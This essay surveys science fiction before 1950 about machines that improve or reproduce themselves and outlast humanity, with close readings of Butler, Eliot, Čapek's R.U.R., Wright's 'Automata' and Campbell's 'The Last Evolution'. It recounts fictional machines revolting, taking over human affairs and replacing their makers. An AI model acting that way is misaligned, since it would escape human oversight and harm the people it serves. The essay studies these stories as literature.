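# Self-Improving Machines That Outlive Humanity in Science Fiction Before 1950

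## What these stories are and where they came from

Between the 1860s and the 1940s, several writers, most of them British or American, imagined machines that improve or multiply and outlast humanity. The idea first appeared in newspaper letters and essays. By the 1930s it was a familiar plot in American science fiction magazines, and John W. Campbell (1910–1971), who later edited one of those magazines, wrote the fullest versions of it.

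In the typical story, people build machines to do their work. People improve the machines at first, and later the machines improve themselves. People with nothing left to do become fewer, weaker or less curious. Then humanity dies out, perhaps through slow decline or because the sun has gone cold, and the machines keep running. In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), invaders from another star end humanity with death rays that kill everything living but leave the machines untouched.

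### Which works belong

A work belongs to the group if its machines improve or reproduce, humanity comes to an end, and the machines continue afterwards. Few works meet all three conditions. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) surveys early writing about evolving machines and is the source of most of the dates and plots below. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so the near-absence of works in other languages from the table is little evidence that such works were rare. A dash in the table means that humanity survives, so the third condition doesn't apply.

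| Work | Published | Machines improve or reproduce | Humanity ends | Machines go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines" (newspaper letter) | 1863 | Yes, with human help | No, humans become domestic animals | – |
| Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* (novel) | 1872 | Yes, with human help | No, though their bodies may waste away | – |
| George Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" (essay) | 1879 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
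| E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" | 1909 | Only self-repair, which fails | No, a few people live on the surface | No |
| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play) | 1920 | Yes, while the formula lasts | All but one man | Left open |
| S. Fowler Wright, "Automata" | 1929 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laurence Manning, "The Call of the Mech-Men" | 1933 | Yes, with human help | No | – |
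| Campbell, "Twilight" | 1934 | Only in prospect | Nearly | Yes |
| Campbell, "The Machine" | 1935 | Yes | No, the machine leaves | – |
| Campbell, "Night" | 1935 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Moore Williams, "Robots Return" | 1938 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joseph E. Kelleam, "Rust" | 1939 | They try and fail | Yes | Not for long |
| Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands ..." | 1947 | Yes | No | – |

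Four of the fourteen stories clearly meet the criteria, and Eliot's is a conversation about the future with hardly any story. "Night" is hard to classify. *John W. Campbell's "Night"*, a blog essay on Dynamic Subspace, describes a "race" of machines with a vast city on Neptune, but such a city might not be growing or changing.

Most of the stories that nearly qualify are excluded because people survive in them, but some are excluded for odder reasons. *Radium Age AI* (Glenn, 2022) describes Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), in which a giant mechanical brain becomes the only intelligence on Earth before a wandering star hits the planet. It also describes Frigyes Karinthy's Hungarian novel *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), in which kindly machines on another planet look forward to human extinction. They regard organic life as a disease of matter and think the First World War may cure it.

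### The terms

"Improve or reproduce" covers several processes that the stories tend not to distinguish. *Machine evolution* means change in machines over generations by variation and selection, even if an engineer does the selecting by keeping good designs and scrapping bad ones. *Self-reproduction* means that a machine, or a society of machines, makes more of its own kind without human help. It does not require improvement, so a factory that builds exact copies of itself counts.

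*Self-design* is a stronger notion, in which a machine designs and builds a successor better than itself, though it may do so only once. *Recursive self-improvement* is repeated self-design in which each successor is better at designing the next. A line of ever faster ships would not qualify unless the ships also became better at designing their successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term *intelligence explosion* in 1965 for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that he expected from this process.

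*Human decline* means a fall in population, or a loss of skill, curiosity or will, among people whose needs are met by machines. *Benevolence* means a machine's lasting disposition to act for the good of humans. It differs from obedience because an obedient machine will carry out a harmful order.

Two more terms describe what happens after the people are gone. *Outlasting* means only that the machines keep running, while *inheritance* means that they carry on human knowledge, aims or memory. A pump still working in an empty city is an example of outlasting without inheritance.

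A self-improving machine also differs from a superhuman mind, which fiction developed separately. In an essay on Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says most readers regard J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) as the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Its hero, Victor Stott, is the son of a famous cricketer who wants a boy without habits so that he can teach him the game from nothing. Victor is born with an enormous head and a mind beyond anyone's, and dies before he can do much with it. No one designed his mind, and he doesn't use it to design another. Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) is a little closer to a self-improving machine because its hero artificially accelerates his own evolution, but he creates no successor.

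Chiang observes that killing the character spares the author from imagining what such a mind would do. This works for a single prodigy but not for a lineage of machines, where each death leaves a better successor. In Chiang's account, machine superintelligence largely displaced the biological kind in science fiction after the writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that computers would bring it about. "The Last Evolution" already featured machine superintelligence in 1932, so the later change looks more like a shift in fashion than a new invention.

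### Darwin, degeneration and the dying sun

The idea of machines making machines predates Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote of such machines with awe in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), and *Afterword* (2024), an addition to an online history of self-reproducing machines, treats the factories of the Industrial Revolution as a separate inspiration. Writers took from Darwin the idea that machines might descend from earlier machines.

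*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of the same history, finds perhaps the first published version of the comparison in an 1860 article by Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray. Gray wrote that when a man fits a new rig or rudder to an old boat, that is variation. As old boats wear out or sink and people choose the best kinds for each use, one primordial boat in time gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray was using boats to explain species, though he remarked that the variations would pass down "if boats could engender". Three years later, Butler made the machines themselves his subject.

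Popular Darwinism also let writers imagine a successor to humanity without calling on the supernatural, which probably mattered more to the fiction than natural selection did. Older European thought had ranked plants, animals, humans and angels on a fixed scale, with no movement between the ranks. Darwin emphasised branching, without a goal, but Chiang argues that most people nevertheless came to picture evolution as a line. Once humanity was a point on that line, a writer could imagine the next point. One of the last humans in "The Last Evolution" reasons this way when he concedes the end of man, "But not the end of evolution." This is poor biology, because it treats extinction as an advance to something higher.

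The gloomier reading of Darwin was degeneration, the idea that if struggle builds strength and intelligence, comfort may let them waste away. Eliot's narrator expects reliance on machines to leave people "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". H. G. Wells, who had studied biology under Darwin's champion T. H. Huxley, gave the fear its most lasting images. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, H G* dates his article "The Man of the Year Million" to November 1893. In it, natural selection has produced a creature that has a huge head and eyes, delicate hands and a much reduced body, and lives underground in a bath of nutrient fluid. According to *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow*, Wells had tried out the idea as a student in a magazine he edited.

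In *The Time Machine* (1895), the human mind declines too. A traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds two species descended from humanity: the gentle, weak-willed Eloi, who live at leisure above ground, and the bestial Morlocks, who labour below it. Victor Stott, with his oversized head, resembles the man of the year million. The idle populations of the machine stories are closer to the Eloi, since they mostly lose will and curiosity.

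Wells's traveller then goes on for another thirty million years or so and finds the sun a cool red globe, motionless above a dead world. This fitted the science of the time. Nineteenth-century physicists knew of no fuel that could keep the sun hot for very long, and their best explanation was that it shone by slowly shrinking under its own weight, which turned gravitational energy into heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated in 1862 that the sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years and would not do so for many million more, unless it had some unknown source of energy. That source turned out to be the atomic nucleus, and by the 1930s the sun was expected to last for billions of years at least, but writers kept using the image of a dying sun.

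A dying sun suits these stories because it ends humanity without a villain and favours machines, which need neither air nor harvests. Wells left the beach near the end of *The Time Machine* almost empty, while Campbell, in "Night", put a working city on Neptune. The *Automation* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places "Twilight", "Night" and "The Last Evolution" on a dying Earth, but that does not fit "The Last Evolution", whose humans die within days, in the twenty-sixth century, while the sun is still normal.

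### The pulp magazines and John W. Campbell

Pulp magazines were cheap American fiction magazines, named after the coarse wood-pulp paper they were printed on. Hugo Gernsback, who published magazines for radio and electrical hobbyists, launched *Amazing Stories* as their companion in April 1926. He reprinted Wells as a model for new writers, so American readers found *The Time Machine* in the same magazine as the new machine stories. Many of these readers were young, male and keen on gadgets. They argued about the science in the letter columns, which printed their addresses, and the first fan clubs grew out of their correspondence. *Wonder Stories* and *Astounding Stories* soon competed for the same readers. *Weird Tales*, an older magazine of horror and fantasy, published "Automata".

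The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Machines* attributes the near-religious awe in this fiction to the speed of technical change, at a time when science was becoming mysterious again and machines seemed able to do anything. According to the entry, which cites "The Last Evolution" and "The Machine" as examples, such stories mostly lacked any sense of what extravagant technology would do to society. That seems unfair to "The Machine", in which a whole people loses the ability to look after itself. The magazines were not uniformly cheerful either, as David H. Keller and Miles J. Breuer were publishing skeptical stories about automation by 1930.

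Campbell came out of this world. He studied physics at MIT and then at Duke University, and began selling stories as a student. The editor of *Amazing* lost the manuscript of the first story Campbell sold, so his first published story was "When the Atoms Failed", in 1930. He made his name with space adventures on a galactic scale. The critic Malcolm J. Edwards, quoted by Dynamic Subspace, called him "chief rival" to E. E. "Doc" Smith, the leading writer of such stories. "The Last Evolution", published in August 1932 when Campbell was 22, still has the fleets and ray guns of those adventures.

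With "Twilight", in November 1934, Campbell began writing slow, mournful stories about the far future under the name Don A. Stuart, a pseudonym adapted from his wife's maiden name. Two more Stuart stories, "The Machine" and "Night", followed within a year. In 1937 Campbell became editor of *Astounding*. He wrote little fiction after that, but he pressed his contributors to work out more carefully how new machines would change society. "Robots Return", "Rust" and "With Folded Hands ..." all appeared in *Astounding* while he was editor, so his taste may largely explain why the theme persisted after 1937.

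Later critics have condemned Campbell's politics, especially his racism. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) calls him "an open fascist". The novelist Jeannette Ng also called him a fascist in August 2019, while accepting the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, and the sponsor renamed it the Astounding Award later that month.

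## Machines that evolve: from Samuel Butler to "Automata"

Writers who said that machines evolve could have meant that people select better machines, that machines reproduce without people, or that machines design their own offspring. The difference matters in any story where humanity dies out, because evolution that depends on human choices can't continue without people.

The claim about selection seems to start with Asa Gray's boats in 1860, and Samuel Butler extended it to all machinery in 1863. The idea of self-reproduction is older. In *Natural Theology* (1802), as part of an argument for a divine designer, the clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that makes another watch, but his watches only copy themselves. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, added variation and natural selection in a talk at Cambridge around 1867. The talk stayed unpublished until 1994, so George Eliot's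 essay of 1879 seems to be the first printed work in which machines breed unaided and humanity then disappears. Self-design came last, in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), the first work in the group whose machines design their offspring.

### Butler's argument

Butler was farming sheep about 90 miles from Christchurch when he wrote his letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*. In a preface to *Erewhon* more than thirty years later, he remembered it as the first part of the novel he wrote. The finished version is *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that fills three chapters of the novel. The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, destroyed most of their machinery long ago, and the narrator finds and translates the book that explains why.

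Butler begins by treating machines as living things with a line of descent. The lever is the ancestor of them all, and the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, show how far its descendants have developed. In his account, a mechanical kingdom has now appeared, just as plants developed from minerals and animals came after plants. Some machines have useless parts left over from an ancestor, like the rudimentary organs of animals. Machines can also shrink over generations, as the watch did in descending from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to use watches, clocks might go extinct.

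Butler says that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection played among plants and animals. This is a fair, if limited, description of how engineering works, but he needs further premises to conclude that machines will become our masters. Farmers breed sheep to suit farmers, and selection by usefulness should likewise make machines better servants.

The first of these is speed. Machines have advanced with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants have hardly progressed. In *Erewhon*, the writer of the treatise supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and points to what machines have done in the last thousand, one twenty-thousandth of that time. He asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million years. He says he fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they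 are becoming something very different", and he expects no comparable advance in human minds or bodies.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Machines changed quickly because people kept inventing them, so Butler was largely measuring how fast people learn and pass on what they know. He gives no reason to think the pace would continue without human inventors. A thousand years of progress is also little evidence about the next twenty million.

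Butler writes that every day more men are "bound down as slaves to tend" machines, and more devote their lives to improving them. People feed the machines, repair them when they are sick, and make new machines from their corpses. In *Erewhon*, money sustains this work. People pay for better machines because they believe it is in their interest, and the machines, in the language of the treatise, prey on a human preference for material over spiritual goods.

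Butler's last premise is that nobody can undo this dependence. He calls for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection shows servitude has already begun. But needing a thing is different from obeying it. People can't give up wheat either, and few would say that wheat governs them. The premise is plausible only in a narrower form, that a society may come to need its machines so badly that it can no longer choose to live without them.

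Butler concludes from all this that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that the only question is when. The writer in *Erewhon* has the same fear but proposes a more moderate policy. He would destroy only the more advanced machines, which he admits are harmless in themselves, while people can still stop machines from developing further.

### Why the machines would be kind

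In 1863 Butler predicts that machines will become supreme and that people will live comfortably under them. Man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better in captivity than he does in his present wild state. The machines will be free of jealousy, avarice and guilty conscience. Butler says that people generally treat their animals with great kindness, and that eating animals has added far more to the animals' happiness than it has taken away. He kept sheep for a living, so he probably didn't mean this entirely seriously.

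Butler's joke contains a serious argument that machines would look after people out of self-interest. They need people to feed and mend them and to deliver their young, a job he says "will remain always in our hands". He asks readers to imagine Britain with every animal dead and all foreign trade cut off. Many people would die, and the machines would be at least as badly off if mankind vanished.

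This sort of kindness would last only as long as the machines depended on people. A few lines later Butler allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people would like them to, but he doesn't ask what would then happen to the people. If he had, he might have reached Eliot's conclusion sixteen years before she did. Butler was less cheerful by 1872, when he published *Erewhon*. The writer in that book doubts that human moral influence will keep machines in order, because it will never be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine". He also worries that machines will make strong and weak people equally capable, and that human bodies will waste away with less selection acting on them.

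### The objections about breeding and minds

The obvious objection is that machines don't breed, and in the letter Butler half accepts it. He says nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines", but courtship among engines looks very remote. He adds only that machinery already helps to make machinery, often of its own kind.

Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler had a better answer. A writer in the book claims that machines' lack of a reproductive system "is only apparent". According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, this writer argues that nearly every machine has been made partly by other machines. A complicated machine resembles "a city or society" more than a single animal, so no one machine needs to copy itself whole. Many flowers rely on bees to pollinate them, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody denies that flowers and ants reproduce.

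Butler's argument improves when he attributes reproduction to a group of machines instead of a single one. A lathe can't make a lathe by itself, but a factory full of lathes, hammers and furnaces can make the parts for another factory. His comparison with bees also reveals a gap in the argument, because engines depend on mechanics as some flowers depend on bees, and those flowers would die out without them. Butler makes a good case that machines reproduce with human help, but he needs a further argument to show that they could do it alone.

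Another objection is that machines have no minds. The writer in *Erewhon* answers it with examples from plants. A fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If these actions, which people call mechanical, involve a little consciousness, then the higher machines may have a little too. If they involve none, then conscious humans are descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could likewise descend from the unconscious machines of 1872. The second argument is better, although it shows only that conscious machines are possible, not that we should expect them.

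One example in the treatise comes close to answering the objection about breeding. When one travelling machine sounds a warning, another gives way, but only because its driver hears the sound. A later machine might hear the warning itself and no longer need a driver to listen, and progress might remove the need for a mechanic in the same way.

In "Ye Machine", which he read to a small Cambridge discussion society, Marshall described a machine that could evolve without a person selecting the better versions. Its brain was a mass of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine tightened a band between them, so that in time the movement of one would set off the other and the machine would learn by association. It might also make copies of itself. These would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Marshall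 thought that a very powerful machine of this type might discover unknown laws of nature and dig its own coal. "Ye Machine" is the clearest nineteenth-century description of machines evolving by natural selection, but hardly anyone heard it, and it probably had no effect on the fiction.

### How far Butler was joking

Reviewers of *Erewhon* took the chapters on machines as an attack on Darwin, and Butler was anxious to correct them. In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with some ingenuity and distortion. His real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that reasons from the natural world to the religious one. He had kept quiet about this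 because the book already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and because an explanation would have spoiled both the plausibility and the fun. He hinted at the target in the preface to the second edition. In a later letter, he promised Darwin a copy of that edition, in which he had set himself straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

Scholars still disagree about what Butler meant. *Babbage Meets Darwin* assumes in a note that the speeches in the novel represent his own thinking because they grew out of his earlier pieces. This is a weak inference, since he told Darwin that the idea had been a joke from the beginning. He had also argued for a different view in "Lucubratio Ebria", which The Press printed in 1865. There he described machines as extra limbs that people have added to themselves, which would mean there is no rival species to fear, and called his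 readers "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Since he published both theories within about two years, he was more likely trying out arguments than stating his beliefs.

On the other hand, Butler had good reason to reassure Darwin, because he admired him and did not want to offend him. He also wrote about machines and evolution four times between 1863 and 1872, which suggests that he did not think the subject was nonsense. E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, called him "a master of the oblique" and thought he muddled the actual and the impossible on purpose. The most likely reading is that Butler did not expect machines to take over, but was seriously interested in whether anything separates an organism from a machine.

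Later readers often took Butler's joke as a serious prophecy. In 1951, Alan Turing referred to Butler when he discussed machines outstripping people. Monti's *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction* quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, writing in 1960 of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler". Butler had told Darwin that he did not foresee any such catastrophe.

### George Eliot's unconscious successors

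Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* starts from an argument about jobs. England had been debating for decades what would happen to workers as machines replaced them, a debate that Monti and other scholars call the Machinery Question. In the essay, an optimist named Trost assures the narrator that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work and free people for higher things. The narrator is not comforted and, at the sight of a Bank of England machine that weighs gold sovereigns one at a time and throws out the light ones, thinks that "steely organisms" may one day supersede humanity.

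Trost replies, as Butler did in 1863, that machines need people to build them, feed them and read their results, so "When we cease, they cease." The narrator answers with Trost's own claim that better machines need less attention. If so, there may eventually be a machine that needs none, which gathers its own materials, repairs its own wear and reproduces by splitting or budding, as simple organisms do. It might come about "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result". Such a machine would have no use for people, which removes Butler's guarantee that machines would treat people well.

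Eliot's machines don't attack anyone. By the time they arrive, the human population has already shrunk as demand for its work has fallen. Most of those who remain have degenerated in mind and body, and the clever minority have worn out their nerves trying to follow the machines' discoveries. Natural selection then drives humanity "altogether out of the field". The narrator imagines a parliament of machines in which one honourable instrument discharges a powerful current at another, "entirely without animosity". Butler's treatise suggested that machines might become conscious, but Eliot's narrator calls consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things" and pictures a planet full of orations and discussions with nobody there to hear them.

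Eliot's narrator uses natural selection loosely. Organisms compete for something, and Marshall's machines compete for fuel, but the narrator never says what people and machines compete for. Humanity has declined almost to extinction before the new machines appear, so natural selection is mainly a name for the outcome. The machines can outlive humanity because they reproduce themselves, and the only argument that they will do so is an extrapolation from machines that need less and less tending.

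Like Butler, Eliot provides a disclaimer, but she puts it in the essay itself, while Butler saved his for a private letter and a preface. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator answers that "Nobody really holds them", and that they have as much to do with real belief as walking on one's head for a show has to do with running away from an explosion.

Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. She may have, or she may have been alluding to it openly, since she took her title from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and many readers had supposed the anonymous *Erewhon* to be its sequel. Sales of *Erewhon* fell by 90 percent when Butler's name came out. But Eliot hardly needed either book. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, she read the *Origin* within days of its publication, came to know Darwin, and lived with George Henry Lewes,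 who was writing about whether animals are machines. Her machines, which can split or bud with no people left to help them, also go well beyond Butler's bees and ants.

### The lost formula in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek built the plot of *R.U.R.* around the problem of reproduction. His robots are made biochemically to look like people, but they have no feelings and cannot have children. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a later chapter of the same online history, robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots, and humans hold only the most senior jobs. This is almost Butler's society of machines, but the robots still lack the formula for the living material from which the factory makes them. Rossum, the factory's founder, wrote it down before he died, and the managers keep it in a safe.

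One of the factory's scientists experiments with robots that can feel pain and irritation. The robots come to despise their masters and revolt. Meanwhile, people have almost stopped having children, for reasons the play doesn't explain. The robots eventually surround the factory, where the last humans are holding out. The humans have only the formula to bargain with, since without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. The chapter compares the formula to the robots' DNA.

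The bargain fails because Helena, the factory director's wife, has already burned the papers. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do, and order him to rediscover the secret, but he can't. At the end he finds two robots, Primus and another Helena, who have fallen in love. Each offers to die in place of the other, and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek doesn't say whether they can have children, but if they can, the robots survive by becoming something like people.

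There is little machine evolution in the play. The robots change because a scientist alters them, and the alterations stop when the robots win. Čapek adds the point that reproduction takes knowledge as well as labour. His robots can operate every machine in the factory, but none understands the substance they are made from. If a robot could have worked out the formula itself, it would not have needed the safe, and the war would have ended very differently.

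### "Automata" and machines that design

In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall, defending divine creation, said that no machine could take this last step. He seems to have accepted that a machine might copy itself, but wrote that no inventor "expects that machine to evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". If Hall was right, a lineage of machines could never become more complex than its first member without outside help. The mathematician John von Neumann showed some fifty years later that Hall was wrong. Wright had ignored the supposed limit in his fiction well before then.

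"Automata" appeared in *Weird Tales* in September 1929. The publication record in Author Wars' *Automata* lists reprints in 1932, 1947 and 1949, so the story remained available throughout the years when Campbell was writing and editing. Wright extends the accelerating technology of his day into the far future. Machines eventually stop needing people to service them, unlike Butler's kindly machines, which depended on human attention. Wright's machines reproduce themselves and become able to design their own offspring, so people are no longer needed even as inventors. The machines take over completely and the human race dies out.

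Wright presents this as the next, practically unavoidable stage of evolution. Only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented it, and that war would also have had to destroy the conditions for producing more. Butler, joking or not, told his readers to declare war on machines, whereas Wright's war sounds like a catastrophe that would save humanity by accident.

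Wright also compares the people of the early twentieth century, standing in silent admiration around machines that turned out newspapers and needles, with the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter. The ape could not have foreseen a cathedral dome. This image fits the story better than Butler's clocks and watches. A thirteenth-century clockmaker would have understood what a watch was for, since it is a smaller clock, but a machine designed by other machines might have purposes that mean as little to people as a cathedral's would to the ape.

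In this story machines begin to design themselves, work that Gray's boat-builders and Butler's engineers had done for them. This isn't necessarily recursive self-improvement, since the machines need not get better at designing.

### What selection by humans leaves out

Not all later writers followed Wright. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), two explorers find robots from another world that have lived in caverns under the Earth since their spaceship was damaged tens of thousands of years ago. The robots are amused that humans consider themselves the masters of their machines. They explain in broken English that as long as people believe this, people will feed and tend their machines and build better ones every year: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

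This is Butler's argument as a machine would tell it, and it is sharper in one respect. Butler's readers could at least feel uneasy about their servitude, whereas Manning's humans work harder because they think they are in charge. His robots are right about who does the labour but less convincing about who benefits, because the people who do the work also decide which machines to keep. A railway company scraps a bad locomotive when it is losing money on it, without considering whether that is good for locomotives.

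Selection by humans can still explain why machines improve and why they need less and less attention, since attention costs money. It might even make them nearly independent because, as Butler noticed, people would be delighted to own engines that bred. But it can't explain any improvement after the people have gone. With no users left, no machine is more useful than another, and the survivors can only go on as they are until they wear out.

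If machines copy themselves with small errors, natural selection of the kind Marshall described could take over at that point, but it works slowly and without foresight. The machines have to build every variant to test it, and most variants will fail or be no better. Selection also favours whatever leaves the most copies, and a machine no cleverer than a beetle could do that if it was good at finding coal. A story that runs until the sun goes cold may leave enough time for something remarkable to evolve, but in "The Last Evolution" the machines have to produce something far better than themselves before the war is lost. A machine that designs other machines can reject a bad plan without building it, make several changes at once that would be useless on their own, and work on a problem that none of its ancestors met.

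## Machines that design their successors: "The Last Evolution"

The machines' takeover in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" extends into the far future. In Campbell's "The Last Evolution," published three years later, the machines design their successors in two or three days. While an alien fleet kills almost everyone on Earth, the planet's machines build a better scientist, which builds a better one still, which builds a being of pure force.

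Amazing Stories ran "The Last Evolution" over eight pages in 1932 and put space pirates on the cover. In a blurb above the story, the magazine supposed that countless people dream of reaching "the acme of evolution" and asked how many would give up their human weaknesses to get there. The blurb is an odd introduction because no human evolves in the story.

The narrator is F-2, the second of the new scientists, writing about 125,000 years afterwards. F-2 can describe events from before it was built because its maker gave it the memories of all the earlier machines. One of the beings of force then carries the record back in time. The last few lines seem to come from a human who has read the record on thin sheets of metal and decided to treat it as fiction. The closing remark that "machines are indeed better than man" is probably this reader's, though Boing Boing credits it to the machine narrator.

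The free online text follows a March 1961 reprint, which reverses the meaning of two lines by dropping a negative from each. In the 1932 printing, a scientist says the invaders don't realize that the machines are their deadliest enemies, and a machine complains that its side has no means of attack. The 1932 printing has errors too. In three places it prints "F-2" where the machine must be F-1, so F-2 appears to hum and build before it exists.

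### People and machines in 2538

By 2538, people have been developing machines for six centuries. They made an artificial ear first, then an eye and, much later, a brain. By 2500 the machines could think and act entirely on their own. They now keep about two million people in comfort and have begun to decide how everyday life works. For example, they have introduced counting in twelves because it is more logical than counting in tens.

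A few people still do science alongside the machines. A machine can take any idea, however simple, and work out everything that follows from it. F-2 claims that even the older models could have constructed the whole universe in their minds from any three facts. People have an "illogical, brilliant imagination" that sees a result vaguely, without knowing why it is true or how to reach it. A person may therefore reach the answer sooner, though the machine always gets there eventually. F-2 also claims that the machine is always right, but F-2 itself makes two serious mistakes later in the story.

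The machines are already more intelligent than their human partners, as the human scientist Roal tells them. They have been doing research with people for a century, and new models of science-machine are still appearing. But before the invasion, none of them seems to have built anything far more advanced than itself.

### The invasion

The Outsiders come from another star, which is never identified. A hundred of their ships, each about 1,500 feet long, attack a transport machine on its way from Mars to Earth. Investigator machines three inches across enter two of the damaged ships and report back. The Outsiders have hardly any intelligent machines, but they have the "Ultimate Energy", which comes from annihilating matter completely. Earth's machines have only the weaker power of blasting atoms.

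The machines have no weapons, because they remember no wars. F-2 finds it hard to understand why anyone would destroy things to own them when it would be easier to share. Roal recognizes an invasion at once, and the machines take his word for it because "life alone can understand life". In a few hours they convert mining explosives into torpedoes and furnace heaters into ray guns. They destroy half the fleet beyond the Moon's orbit, and the other half after it has wiped out six human settlements. But the Outsiders have been sending signals home, and investigators that follow the signals find nearly ten thousand more ships on the way.

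At a meeting after the battle, Roal argues that the machines are the real danger to the Outsiders, because people need thousands of years to change and machines can adapt overnight. As he says that the machines can easily work out how the Outsiders' force-screen operates, a machine called X-5638 interrupts to say that the secret is simple. It has already built a screen into itself, using elements transmuted from the soil, and another machine fires a heat ray at it to demonstrate. X-5638 has improved itself by altering its own body, but it has not built a successor.

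C-R-21, the chief of the machine rulers, then sets two problems to be solved before the main fleet arrives, how to stop the death beams and how to release the Ultimate Energy. Roal leads a small group working on the energy, and Trest, the other great human scientist, leads another working on the beams. Nearly all the machines instead start building a new machine that will be a better scientist. This is risky because they have only a few days, and the plan will work only if the new machine is fast enough to make up for the time spent building it.

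### The line of designs

| Design | Designer | Memory and material | Energy source | Time taken | What became of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing science-machines | People at first, then not stated | Atomic memory in metal and crystal | Blasting atoms | Six centuries of development | The Outsiders kill all but two humans |
| F-1 | Nearly all the machines, led by MX-3401 | Pooled memory of every science, in a large domed case | Blasting atoms, with stronger generators | One day | They die out long before F-2 writes |
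| F-2 | F-1, after a hint from Roal | Electronic memory of unlimited capacity, in bluish metal, half a man's size | Annihilating matter | Not stated, within one night | F-2 dissolves F-1 |
| C-R-U-1, a ruler | F-2 | Smaller than F-2, memory not stated | Not stated, probably annihilating matter | Not stated, straight after F-2 | F-2 carries on working |
| First sphere | F-2 | Pure force, white, about a foot across | Not stated | Hours for a power plant, half an hour for the sphere | F-2 survives its attack and destroys it |
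| Golden sphere | F-2, joined by C-R-U-1 | Memory held in space itself | Drawn from space itself | The rest of the night | F-2 wears out after about 125,000 years |

The machines make F-1 mainly by pooling what they know. They fill its case with a new kind of memory unit and copy in everything the science-machines have learned, which takes up only about a tenth of the space. Earlier machines had specialized (one was the greatest chemist, for example), but F-1 can combine facts that were previously held in separate minds. It also has "a widely different type of thought-combine", though Campbell says nothing more about how it thinks.

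F-1 builds F-2 out of air. It sucks the air into a field that transmutes it into metal, then shapes the metal with tentacles and beams of force. Starting the new machine takes so much power that F-1 burns out its own generators and melts a science-machine that has come too close. F-2 first considers whether F-1 is worth repairing, and decides against it because "my type is better". No one watching, human or machine, objects when F-2 plays a beam of light over F-1 and draws the metal back along the beam until nothing remains.

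F-2 uses force alone, not tentacles, to build C-R-U-1. The new ruler immediately tells its maker that the work is only partly done. F-2 therefore copies the Outsiders' death beam in a few minutes, tests it by killing a guinea pig, and says it believes no screen can stop the beam. C-R-U-1 organizes the other machines, and within hours they have built a huge automatic machine on bare rock. A few hours later, thousands of small, intelligent warships are leaving the ground.

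The story gives few clock times, but it mentions dawns and nights often enough to put the main events in order.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| First day | The machines build F-1 |
| First night | F-1 builds F-2, F-2 builds C-R-U-1, and the machines build their fleet |
| Second day | The main enemy fleet arrives at dawn and kills all but two people, then retreats, and F-2 starts on a power plant |
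| Second night | F-2 finishes the plant, makes and destroys the first sphere, and tries again |
| Third day | The golden sphere appears at sunrise and sends the Outsiders home |

The whole line takes two days if F-1's "day" means the hours of daylight, and about two and a half if it means 24 hours. Boing Boing says the machines evolve in a single night, which is true of F-2 and C-R-U-1 but leaves out the spheres. C-R-21 says the enemy's reinforcements are several days away, but they seem to arrive after little more than one day.

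Nearly all the machines work for a day to make F-1, which then makes F-2 by itself in part of a night. F-2 invents things that F-1 could not, so this counts as recursive self-improvement. C-R-U-1 is a side branch because it directs the work of others and designs no successor. Progress slows after F-2, which needs a power plant, many hours and two attempts to make a being of force. That looks more like a difficult engineering project than an intelligence explosion.

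### Roal's guess about hydrogen

F-1 holds all the science on Earth, and one of its first acts is to ask Roal, a man lying on a couch, what he is thinking. It has already overheard some of his thoughts. They seemed illogical, but it followed them slowly and found that he was right to start from hydrogen.

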